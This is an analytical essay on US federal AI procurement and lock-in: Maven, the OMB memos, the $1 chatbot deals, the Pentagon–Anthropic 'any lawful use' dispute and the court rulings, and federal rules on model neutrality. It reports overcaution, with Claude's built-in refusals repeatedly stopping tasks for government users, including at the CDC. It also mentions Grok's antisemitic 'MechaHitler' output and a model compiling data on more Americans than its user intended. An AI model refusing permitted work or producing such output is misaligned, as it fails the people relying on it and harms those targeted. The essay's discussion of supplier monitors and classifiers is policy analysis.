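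## 2017 to 2025: The first military and civilian AI contracts

The Pentagon was buying AI from commercial suppliers years before any company sought FedRAMP authorization for a chatbot. In April 2017 it started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was its main industry partner. Thousands of Google employees protested against the work, and in June 2018 the company told them it would not renew the contract.

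Palantir, a data-analysis company, quickly took over Google's contract, according to Toh and Mullins. Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai, which specializes in image recognition, also worked on Maven. The program could continue without its main supplier because several companies knew how to build the models it needed, and the military still had the video. The second condition for lock-in, a purchase that makes leaving a supplier costlier, barely applied at that stage.

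### The platform and the models inside it

Maven's main product since then has been the Maven Smart System, software for planning and directing military operations. It combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools use that data to recommend actions, including strikes on specific targets. US forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

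Public money paid for the system's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract for the system worth up to $480 million. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

The system's tools include language models from other companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. In outline, an officer types a question, and Palantir's software finds the records the officer has permission to see. The software sends the question and records to the model, then displays the answer or uses it to draft the next step. The model interprets the language, while the platform holds the data, the permissions and the connections to other military systems.

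Replacing a model leaves most of that in place, although staff may have to rewrite and retest instructions that worked with the old one. Replacing the platform would mean moving all of it, so the Maven contracts made the platform harder to replace than the models. Toh and Mullins see the data as the military's deepest dependency and want the government to rebuild its own capacity to run such systems, even at a higher initial cost. Their argument explains why leaving Palantir would be expensive, but the Pentagon has kept expanding its use of the platform and shows little sign of preferring another.

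### Suppliers write the first usage rules

The first widely known limits on military use of commercial AI came from the suppliers. Days after telling employees it would leave Maven, Google published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons. When language models became commercial products, their makers set limits in usage policies that applied to every customer. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses.

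AI companies' rules on military and intelligence uses changed quickly once governments became likely customers. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its ban on military uses but kept one on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In June 2024 Anthropic announced policy exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, but not to design weapons or run disinformation campaigns. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

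In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude, hosted on Amazon's cloud, through a Palantir system approved for secret information. Tillipman describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company (a maker of the most capable models) on the government's classified networks. Claude came with Anthropic's limits on how it could be used, but the military got it through Palantir, and the arrangement did not settle who would decide if the Pentagon wanted a use that Anthropic prohibited.

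Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, argue that dependence on private AI moves policymaking from Congress and the civil service into purchase contracts, without public input. Companies made the changes of 2024 alone and could have reversed them just as easily, which supports part of this argument but also makes the changes poor evidence of lock-in. A company can change a published policy almost immediately, unless a customer has already written the old version into a contract or built a system that depends on it.

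### The White House memos of 2024 and 2025

Civilian agencies got their own rules for buying AI in September 2024. While the White House was still preparing them, Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* warned that AI contracts could strengthen companies that already dominated chips, cloud computing and data. It proposed that agencies use more than one cloud supplier, keep control of their data, and refuse egress fees, which cloud companies charge customers for taking data out.

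Some of these ideas appeared in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18, 2024). The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which now governs civilian purchases. The table compares their main terms. Interoperability means that systems can exchange and use information, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

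| Subject | M-24-18 (September 2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on agency data** | Contracts should permanently ban suppliers from training public or commercial AI on agency inputs and outputs | Keeps the ban for nonpublic data, unless the agency consents |
| **Rights to work done under the contract** | Broad rights to use, copy and share new code, data and models, where practicable | Rights to code and models, as one of several protections against lock-in |
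| **Portability** | Portable data and models, knowledge transfer and no egress fees, where practicable | Portability and knowledge transfer, with no mention of egress fees |
| **Interoperability** | Agencies must ensure it as far as practicable | Agencies must pay attention to it and may use it to compare bids |
| **Testing by the agency** | Regular tests on the agency's own data, for AI that affects rights or safety | Similar tests for AI contracts in general |
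| **Sharing test results** | Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing them | Contracts must not stop agencies from disclosing them internally |
| **Suppliers' red-team results** | Required for general-purpose generative AI | No requirement |
| **Serious incidents** | Suppliers report within 72 hours, or another prompt period, where practicable | No equivalent term |

The 2025 memo's largest cut was to the rules for buying general-purpose chatbots. In 2024 OMB had required agencies to obtain documents from suppliers on how the model was trained and tested, what red-teaming found and how the supplier responded. It had also encouraged agencies to ask about false answers and about information useful for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Suppliers had to follow good practice to prevent harmful output and make realistic AI-generated images, audio and video identifiable. The 2025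 memo contains none of these provisions.

The later memo is stricter in a few places. OMB extended regular testing to AI that does not obviously affect rights or safety, and removed the words "to the extent practicable" from its advice to hide test data from the supplier. It also told agencies to consider asking for notice before a supplier adds new AI features. But the memo protects only internal disclosure, so a supplier can forbid an agency from publishing its test results. A state or city considering the same product may then have to repeat the tests or do without them.

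The 2024 memo's requirements had little time to become the default. Its general rules covered contracts from solicitations issued on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after publication. The new administration rescinded the memo eleven days later, on April 3. The rules for AI affecting rights or safety had applied since December 2024, but suppliers had little time to build products and paperwork around them, so the administration could drop the red-teaming requirement with almost no loss to anyone who had already complied.

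The replacement memo also had a 180-day delay, to September 30, 2025, so for almost six months neither memo's general contract terms applied to new solicitations. GSA announced most of its cheap chatbot deals during that gap. It could have asked for any of the terms, but the memos did not require it to. Neither memo covered national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

### The Pentagon's four awards and GenAI.mil

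On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the companies were to help develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a series of steps toward a goal. The Pentagon mentioned intelligence, business systems and combat operations but did not specify the missions.

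The awards selected four companies to do the early work and capped what each could earn, with a combined ceiling of $800 million. The Pentagon could still decide how much of that to spend and which company's model to use for each job. Paying four companies at this stage preserved more choice than giving one of them the whole program. Each company could also negotiate its own limits on use, because the awards were other transaction agreements.

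The Pentagon's choice of xAI gives some idea of how it weighed safety at this stage. Days before the announcement, an update had caused the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". This serious public failure did not disqualify xAI. However, these were development agreements, so the award does not mean officials would have approved the same version of Grok for operations.

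On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI to about three million military, civilian and contractor personnel. Google's Gemini for Government was the only model at launch. Staff could use it for research, drafting and analyzing files, including sensitive ones, but not for classified work.

GenAI.mil gave the whole department one place to find chatbots, and the Pentagon later added other models. Google still gained from being first, because staff learned to use the site with Gemini. Its advantage was probably smaller than Palantir's in the Maven Smart System, because a chatbot user can try another model the next day, whereas a targeting system also depends on how its software and data fit together.

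### Chatbots for a dollar or less

The civilian deals made chatbots affordable for almost any agency. GSA (2025) announced in August that each agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 through its schedule of approved products. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) describes the offer as "essentially no cost" for a year. Other companies soon made similar offers under GSA's OneGov program.

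| Product | Price | Length of offer | Some of the extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT Enterprise** | $1 per agency | One year | Training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models |
| **Claude** | $1 per agency | One year | Access for Congress and the courts as well |
| **Gemini for Government** | $0.47 per agency | One year | Separate discounts on Google's cloud |
| **Microsoft Copilot** | Free | One year | Separate discounts on office software and cloud services |
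| **Grok** | $0.42 per organization | 18 months | xAI engineers to help agencies install it |
| **Perplexity Enterprise Pro** | $0.25 per agency | Until April 30, 2027 | A choice of several companies' models |

A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT cost $1 for everyone in an agency, whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. GSA's *OneGov IT*, its online list of the deals, gives the price as $1 per user, which appears to be a mistake. The old schedule price was $191 per user a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

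Training was a substantial part of the offer. MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds* describes introductory materials, guided lessons and an online community for government users. GSA announced that xAI would assign engineers to help agencies fit Grok into their work. Microsoft had provided similar help with its free security upgrades.

The ChatGPT deal covered the chat product but not OpenAI's programming interface, which lets an agency's own software call a model. An agency's staff could therefore summarize documents in ChatGPT for almost nothing, but the agency had to pay separately to build the model into its system for handling benefit claims. This made the offer less valuable, but it also limited how much software an agency would have to rewrite if it left OpenAI.

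Several companies also cut the fees that M-24-18 had told agencies to avoid. Microsoft waived its charges for moving data out of its cloud, and Google halved some of its own. These discounts made switching cheaper, but each supplier offered its discount only for a limited time, and agencies could not count on getting it again.

### Cheap trials and later bills

The best argument for the subscriptions is that agencies could learn about AI before spending much on it. An agency could compare ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for a total of $3.14, less than the price of one ordinary license. GSA says it launched the deals because agencies wanted to try new technology. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, described them as a way to experiment with low-risk uses, according to Briefly's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says*.

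Many agencies took up the offers. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI available to about 3.4 million people. OpenAI said it had more than a million users across federal, state and local government. The first figure includes everyone with access and the second includes state and local users, so neither shows how many federal employees came to rely on the products.

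The savings are also hard to attribute to AI. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* covers 20 agreements, including some for ordinary software that agencies already used. For an agency that would never have paid $191 per user for ChatGPT, the $1 price bought a trial, and counting the whole difference as a saving would exaggerate the benefit.

Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, opposed the deals in their first month. She argued that agencies would come to depend on a few companies, that a breach at one of them could expose data from across the government, and that staff would have to correct the AI's mistakes on top of their normal work. Her warning about a breach applies to any widely used supplier, whatever it charges, but a low price can bring many agencies to the same supplier before they have had time to assess it.

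Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the deals to Microsoft's free upgrades, which she had investigated for ProPublica. The comparison fits the pricing and the suppliers' help with adoption well. But Microsoft was upgrading software that agencies already depended on, while most of the chatbots were new to them, and several rivals were equally cheap at the time.

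Tillipman has a more specific objection. FedScoop reports her view that the deals might not tie agencies to a product technically, but people get used to a tool and avoid the trouble of switching. At a university webinar, she said she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that held her own projects. That personal example shows little about a whole agency. Greenstein's finding that federal offices tended to return to the same mainframe vendor is broader evidence for her view. But those offices had at most one vendor, and no chatbot has quite that advantage at an agency that tries several.

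GSA says on its OneGov page that the deals do not create lock-in, because agencies can choose among products and must still follow the usual ordering rules. That is a good answer for an agency's first order, but it doesn't cover what happens a year later, when staff have saved their work in one product and written instructions based on it.

Agencies could learn little about future costs from the published renewal terms. Google's reseller stated that customers "must renew at a per user price" when the offer ended. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and later prices would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's page gave no renewal terms. At the old schedule price, the agency with 1,000 ChatGPT users would pay $191,000 a year instead of $1, unless it could negotiate a discount.

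Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base renewal prices on use during the trial and to explain their costs. That could protect agencies from arbitrary prices, but it could also help suppliers identify the agencies that would find it hardest to leave.

GSA made some of the later deals last 18 months instead of a year. MeriTalk reports that this was part of an effort to avoid "creep in agencies' infrastructure" after agencies took deals meant to bring large short-term savings. A longer offer lets an agency budget for the full price and gather better evidence on whether the product is worth it. But it also gives staff six more months to get used to the product, so the longer term helps only if the agency uses the time to compare other products.

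Tillipman recommends that agencies negotiate terms for later years while they still have leverage, and prepare to leave. A price cap for the second year and a right to export saved work would address most of her concerns about cost. They wouldn't replace the safety terms missing from the 2025 memo, and an agency that wanted red-team results or incident reports would have to ask for those too. The 120 orders gave GSA some bargaining power, since every supplier wanted users who had nearly free access to become paying customers. GSA later agreed to extend some of the offers and added a deal under which agencies pay for ChatGPT by usage.

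## 2026: The dispute over "any lawful use" terms

In its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted the company's limits on military use of Claude. According to Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, the limits ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Within months, the Pentagon wanted both limits removed.

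*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations and relies mostly on undisputed facts. In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it must first drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Anthropic's military policy already allowed offensive cyber operations.

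On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general rule in an AI strategy memo, which gave officials 180 days, until about July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Tillipman reports that the memo also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't behave quite as intended. The court record shows that the Pentagon had already made the same demand of Anthropic before the memo, although Tillipman traces the conflict to it.

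Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law does not address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

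Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

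Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3, under two laws. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a commentary by Brianna Rosen of Oxford University, calls the designation unprecedented for an American company. The government had previously used such powers against suppliers, such as China's Huawei, with links to foreign adversaries.

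The designation quickly affected companies outside the negotiations. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

### OpenAI's clause

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and addressed surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By March 2, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published amendments to the deal on social media. He later called the original deal "rushed".

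The main amendment bars anyone from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws" and cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and two national security statutes. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that defense intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

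| | Hegseth's standard term | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's amended agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Domestic surveillance** | Any lawful use | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Any lawful use | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits based on existing law and Pentagon policy |
| **Who interprets the limit** | The government | Anthropic sought to keep a say | Mainly the government |
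| **Supplier's technical control** | The memo favors models without usage constraints | None after Claude is running on military systems | OpenAI says it can monitor and block uses |

Under an "any lawful use" term, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide whether a disputed use is lawful, and often nobody else decides before the use happens. If a supplier disagrees, an outside decision will usually come too late to stop the use.

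Suppose analysts buy phone-location records from a commercial broker and ask a model to trace the movements of everyone in an American city, and government lawyers conclude that this is legal. Under Hegseth's standard term, the supplier would have no contractual ground to object, while Anthropic's limit would forbid the use even if it was legal.

Under OpenAI's amendment, whether the analysts can proceed depends on the meaning of "consistent with applicable laws," which the published wording does not settle. If the phrase only explains where the ban comes from, they still cannot proceed. If it limits the ban to surveillance that those laws already forbid, they can, and the amendment adds little to existing law. Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the agreement better, because the agreement leaves the government to interpret the laws and policies it refers to. A defender of OpenAI could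 reply that a promise not to break the law would have been a strange concession to negotiate.

The word "intentionally" creates a different gap. Suppose the analysts ask only for a foreign suspect's contacts, and the model also compiles profiles of 300 Americans. The Pentagon could say that nobody meant to monitor them. Tillipman warns that such an exception could make the ban ineffective unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable side effects. Amodei had earlier raised the possibility that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

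Anthropic's wording also has a gap. It covers only "mass" surveillance, so it would not obviously stop the military from using Claude to follow one American or a few dozen, whereas OpenAI's ban sets no minimum number of people. Rosen points out that neither company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners.

OpenAI also says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". This matters most for autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous testing of such weapons before the military deploys them, is a Pentagon policy that the department can rewrite without asking Congress. If OpenAI's wording works as the company says, the contract would still hold the Pentagon to the older version. But it could not stop the department's lawyers from reading the same text differently later, and the company has not published the full agreement.

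Other suppliers presumably faced the same demand, because Hegseth's memo covered every AI services contract. His remark that other vendors had raised no concerns suggests they would accept the term, but it doesn't show what safeguards they negotiated alongside it.

### Whether a technical safeguard can block a lawful use

OpenAI's main protection may be technical. The company says the Pentagon can reach its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI controls access and monitors use. OpenAI can update its classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests, and employees with security clearances oversee the work. The company calls this arrangement its "safety stack".

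Anthropic had much less control than OpenAI. It gave the finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and could not then see the military's questions, change the model or shut it down. The military version of Claude had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not see them and the monitor could not block anything. OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic had wanted but kept more power to enforce it.

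The published terms do not specify whether the safety stack or the Pentagon prevails if the stack blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. Hegseth's memo favors the Pentagon, because he objects to constraints in the models as well as in the contracts. Altman told employees he hoped good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. On his account, the safeguard depends on OpenAI's models being good enough that the Pentagon tolerates it.

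A supplier can also train its values into a model, so that the model refuses some requests even when the supplier cannot monitor it. Because removing these refusals means training and testing a new version, they would last longer than a monitoring rule, but they give the Pentagon the same reason to look for another model.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because different courts review the two laws Hegseth had used. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27.

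Section 3252 of the military code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of this risk, that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary, and that the law gave him no power to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand.

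The government had little evidence. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo from Michael, dated three days after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model after delivery, and the government did not contradict this. The Pentagon and cloud companies also tested each new version before approving it. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings people cannot inspect.

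The Pentagon's conduct also made its stated fear hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about contract wording, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company.

The ruling does not prevent the Pentagon from insisting on "any lawful use". Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her earlier order did not require it to keep using Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

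### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which allowed only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear Anthropic's challenge. On April 8, that court refused to suspend the designation. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On September 25, they upheld the designation by 2 to 1.

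Much of the judges' disagreement was about the word "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, sets out both readings. The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary meaning, to skillfully arrange or control something, and read "deny" as only declining to allow. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

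Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limit its meaning to deceptive and subversive acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

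Henderson's reading seems to suit ordinary contracts better. Software companies routinely restrict what customers may do and disable features when customers break the rules. Under the majority's definitions, almost any such company could "manipulate" its product to "deny" a function. But the law's broader wording gives the majority's reading some support. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Katsas stressed the phrase "any person", where Section 3252 uses "an adversary". He also wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

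The two courts can therefore both be right about their statutes, but they disagreed about other parts of the case. Anthropic had presented evidence that it had no remote off switch. Katsas replied that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". His point is fair for replacement models, and no test covers everything a model might do. But Lin had noted that the government never explained why testing each new version would be inadequate, and the worry about new versions applies to every AI supplier.

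They also drew different lessons from Claude's past refusals. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone there thought the refusals were malicious. Those refusals are weak evidence about the separate version Anthropic made for national security users.

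The courts disagreed most directly on free speech. The majority found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Lin found that the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment. The private negotiations had stayed respectful, and officials raised the idea of a designation only after the dispute became public. Her explanation better fits the timing and Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance". But Anthropic also refused the term publicly the day before the designation, so we cannot fully separate the two motives by timing.

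On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history supports a narrower reading of the threats it covers than the majority drew from dictionary definitions. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive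 branch, which is a small number to forecast from.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected leaders should control the military and that voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the conservative America First Policy Institute, adds that military operations become less predictable when a supplier controls lawful uses. As an example, Michael said in court that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. If that account is accurate, a commander could lose time waiting for a company to answer.

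Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He and the Pentagon disagreed over whether Anthropic had to provide a product for every decision the Pentagon might make. Democratic control of the military is a good reason for the government to reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to penalize the supplier for offering them. The Pentagon could have ended the contract for convenience, paying Anthropic's costs and a reasonable profit on work already done, and held a new competition. Other contractors could then have kept using Claude.

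An "any lawful use" term also lets the Pentagon decide questions that elected lawmakers have not settled. The term already excludes any kind of surveillance that a law clearly forbids, so it matters most where the law is silent or unclear.

Anthropic's case rests partly on technical knowledge. Its engineers train and test Claude, so they should know more than most buyers about where it fails. This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Testing can help show whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, though the answer may change with the next version. An AI company has no special authority on whether the government should track millions of people, which is mostly a question of rights. A supplier might also exaggerate a model's weaknesses to avoid work it objects to, so the military has good reason to run its own tests.

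Either side can use a model's unpredictability to support its case. Anthropic treated Claude's possible mistakes as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that at the May hearing Katsas and Rao treated the model's unpredictability as a reason the Pentagon might distrust Anthropic. But if unpredictability is a security risk, replacing Claude with another unpredictable model removes only the part of the risk that comes from Anthropic.

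Tillipman argues that neither side's contract terms should replace public law, partly because the parties can change them without a public debate. For example, a public backlash led OpenAI to rewrite a military surveillance rule in its contract within days. The change may have improved the rule, but other officials and another chief executive could remove it just as quickly. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide these matters, and Rosen likewise argues that contracts cannot substitute for a proper system of oversight.

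Their argument is convincing on who should make lasting rules, but less helpful on what a supplier should do before those rules exist. Congress may take years to act, and without contractual limits the Pentagon's interpretation would apply in the meantime. The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says, but they leave the gaps that caused the dispute. Congress could also hold the public debate that Tillipman wants and still enact the Pentagon's position, without the limits Anthropic wanted.

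### The 2027 defense bill

Congress usually makes military policy in an annual defense authorization act. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a bill and has no effect until it becomes law. Its research title includes a pilot program for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems, autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, and a plan for drone units. Its procurement title includes standards for autonomous defenses against small drones.

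These headings concern security and equipment, and none suggests a rule on who interprets "lawful" or whether a supplier may forbid a use. The bill may still contain such a rule in its acquisition title, where rules on contract terms usually belong.

Congress has shown it is willing to write contract defaults into law. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) compared the earlier House and Senate versions in July and described both as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Each would have made a standard set of government rights the default in contracts, so that the military could more easily repair what it buys. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by requiring every contract to ban particular uses or to require that Congress be notified before the military begins them.

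### Whether a later administration could reverse the term

The "any lawful use" term clearly meets the first condition for lock-in, because the Pentagon had an alternative, which it had chosen in July 2025 when it accepted Anthropic's limits.

Little evidence supports the second condition, that the terms become harder to abandon over time. A new defense secretary could withdraw Hegseth's memo in a day and offer suppliers an amendment to their contracts. Anthropic would presumably welcome its old limits back, and a supplier that preferred the broader term would lose little by accepting narrower ones. The Trump administration replaced the Biden-era memo on civilian AI purchases with similar ease. Changing many contracts would take officials time, especially as GSA has pursued a similar clause for civilian agencies, but the work would mostly be paperwork.

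The third condition cannot yet hold, because the officials who wrote the "any lawful use" term still want it. For now, the term remains the default because the Pentagon's leaders prefer it. Claude was harder to remove than the limits on its use. Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic in one day, but the department gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could outlast the policy. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports the 17 former officials' warning that the decision applies nationwide, since no other appeals court reviews these designations. Even if a future secretary lifted Anthropic's designation and accepted its limits, a later one could use the precedent against any supplier that restricted military use. This is path dependence, because an early dispute has changed the bargaining position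 of every later supplier. But the ruling does not make the government's own policy harder to reverse, and the full court or the Supreme Court could overturn the ruling.

The ruling may also discourage the kind of safeguard that OpenAI kept. If a company counts as a supply chain risk because it can deny the military a function, a company that monitors and blocks requests fits the definition at least as well as one whose limits exist only in a contract. A supplier could reduce its legal risk by giving up technical control, and restoring that control later might require new software, security approvals and tests.

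Lock-in would be more likely if the Pentagon built surveillance or weapons systems that the older limits would have forbidden. To restore those limits, a later secretary would have to take the systems out of service, retrain the people who relied on them and find another way to do the work. That would be far harder than changing a sentence in a contract.

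## 2025 to 2026: Federal rules on testing and model behaviour

Federal rules also cover how a model answers, a separate issue from the dispute with Anthropic over what the military could use a model for. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two principles for the large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that agencies buy. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the main wording. The "truth-seeking" principle calls for accurate, objective answers that acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "ideological neutrality" principle calls for nonpartisan models that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may still build in a partisan judgment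 if the user asks for it or can readily find it.

An agency can test the first principle more easily than the second. It can ask a model 500 questions with known answers and count the mistakes. To test neutrality, it might ask for short biographies of a Democratic senator and a Republican one and compare the tone. But the two careers differ, so someone has to decide how much the tone should differ. The order's only example of a dogma comes from one side of American politics, so agencies may look harder for bias in that direction.

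### What a supplier has to document

OMB applied the order to agencies in December 2025 through memo M-26-04. Under the Pentagon's guidance on the memo, an office buying an LLM must get enough information from the supplier to judge whether the model follows the two principles. According to the guidance, suppliers closer to the model's developer can usually provide more. A developer knows how it trained its model, while an integrator reselling it may have little beyond the public documentation.

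GSA drew up a detailed list of documents in March 2026 as part of a draft contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). If the government asked, a supplier had to provide:

- system cards or similar documents on how the system works and makes decisions
- the methods it used to test for violations of the two principles
- known biases, limitations and problems with truthfulness, along with performance figures
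- evidence that its privacy controls worked

The draft asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier that had never tested its model for a problem might have had nothing to hand over. A contracting officer could have objected that the documents were insufficient to show compliance, but the draft did not set a minimum number of tests or a passing score. The government would also have had to keep confidential documents private unless a law required disclosure, which would have made it harder for a state or city to learn from a federal review.

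Some of the evidence would have come from the system itself. If a model reasoned in steps, searched for documents or took actions, it would have had to summarize those steps and link to its sources. That would have helped an official check a single answer but would not have shown how often the model was wrong.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

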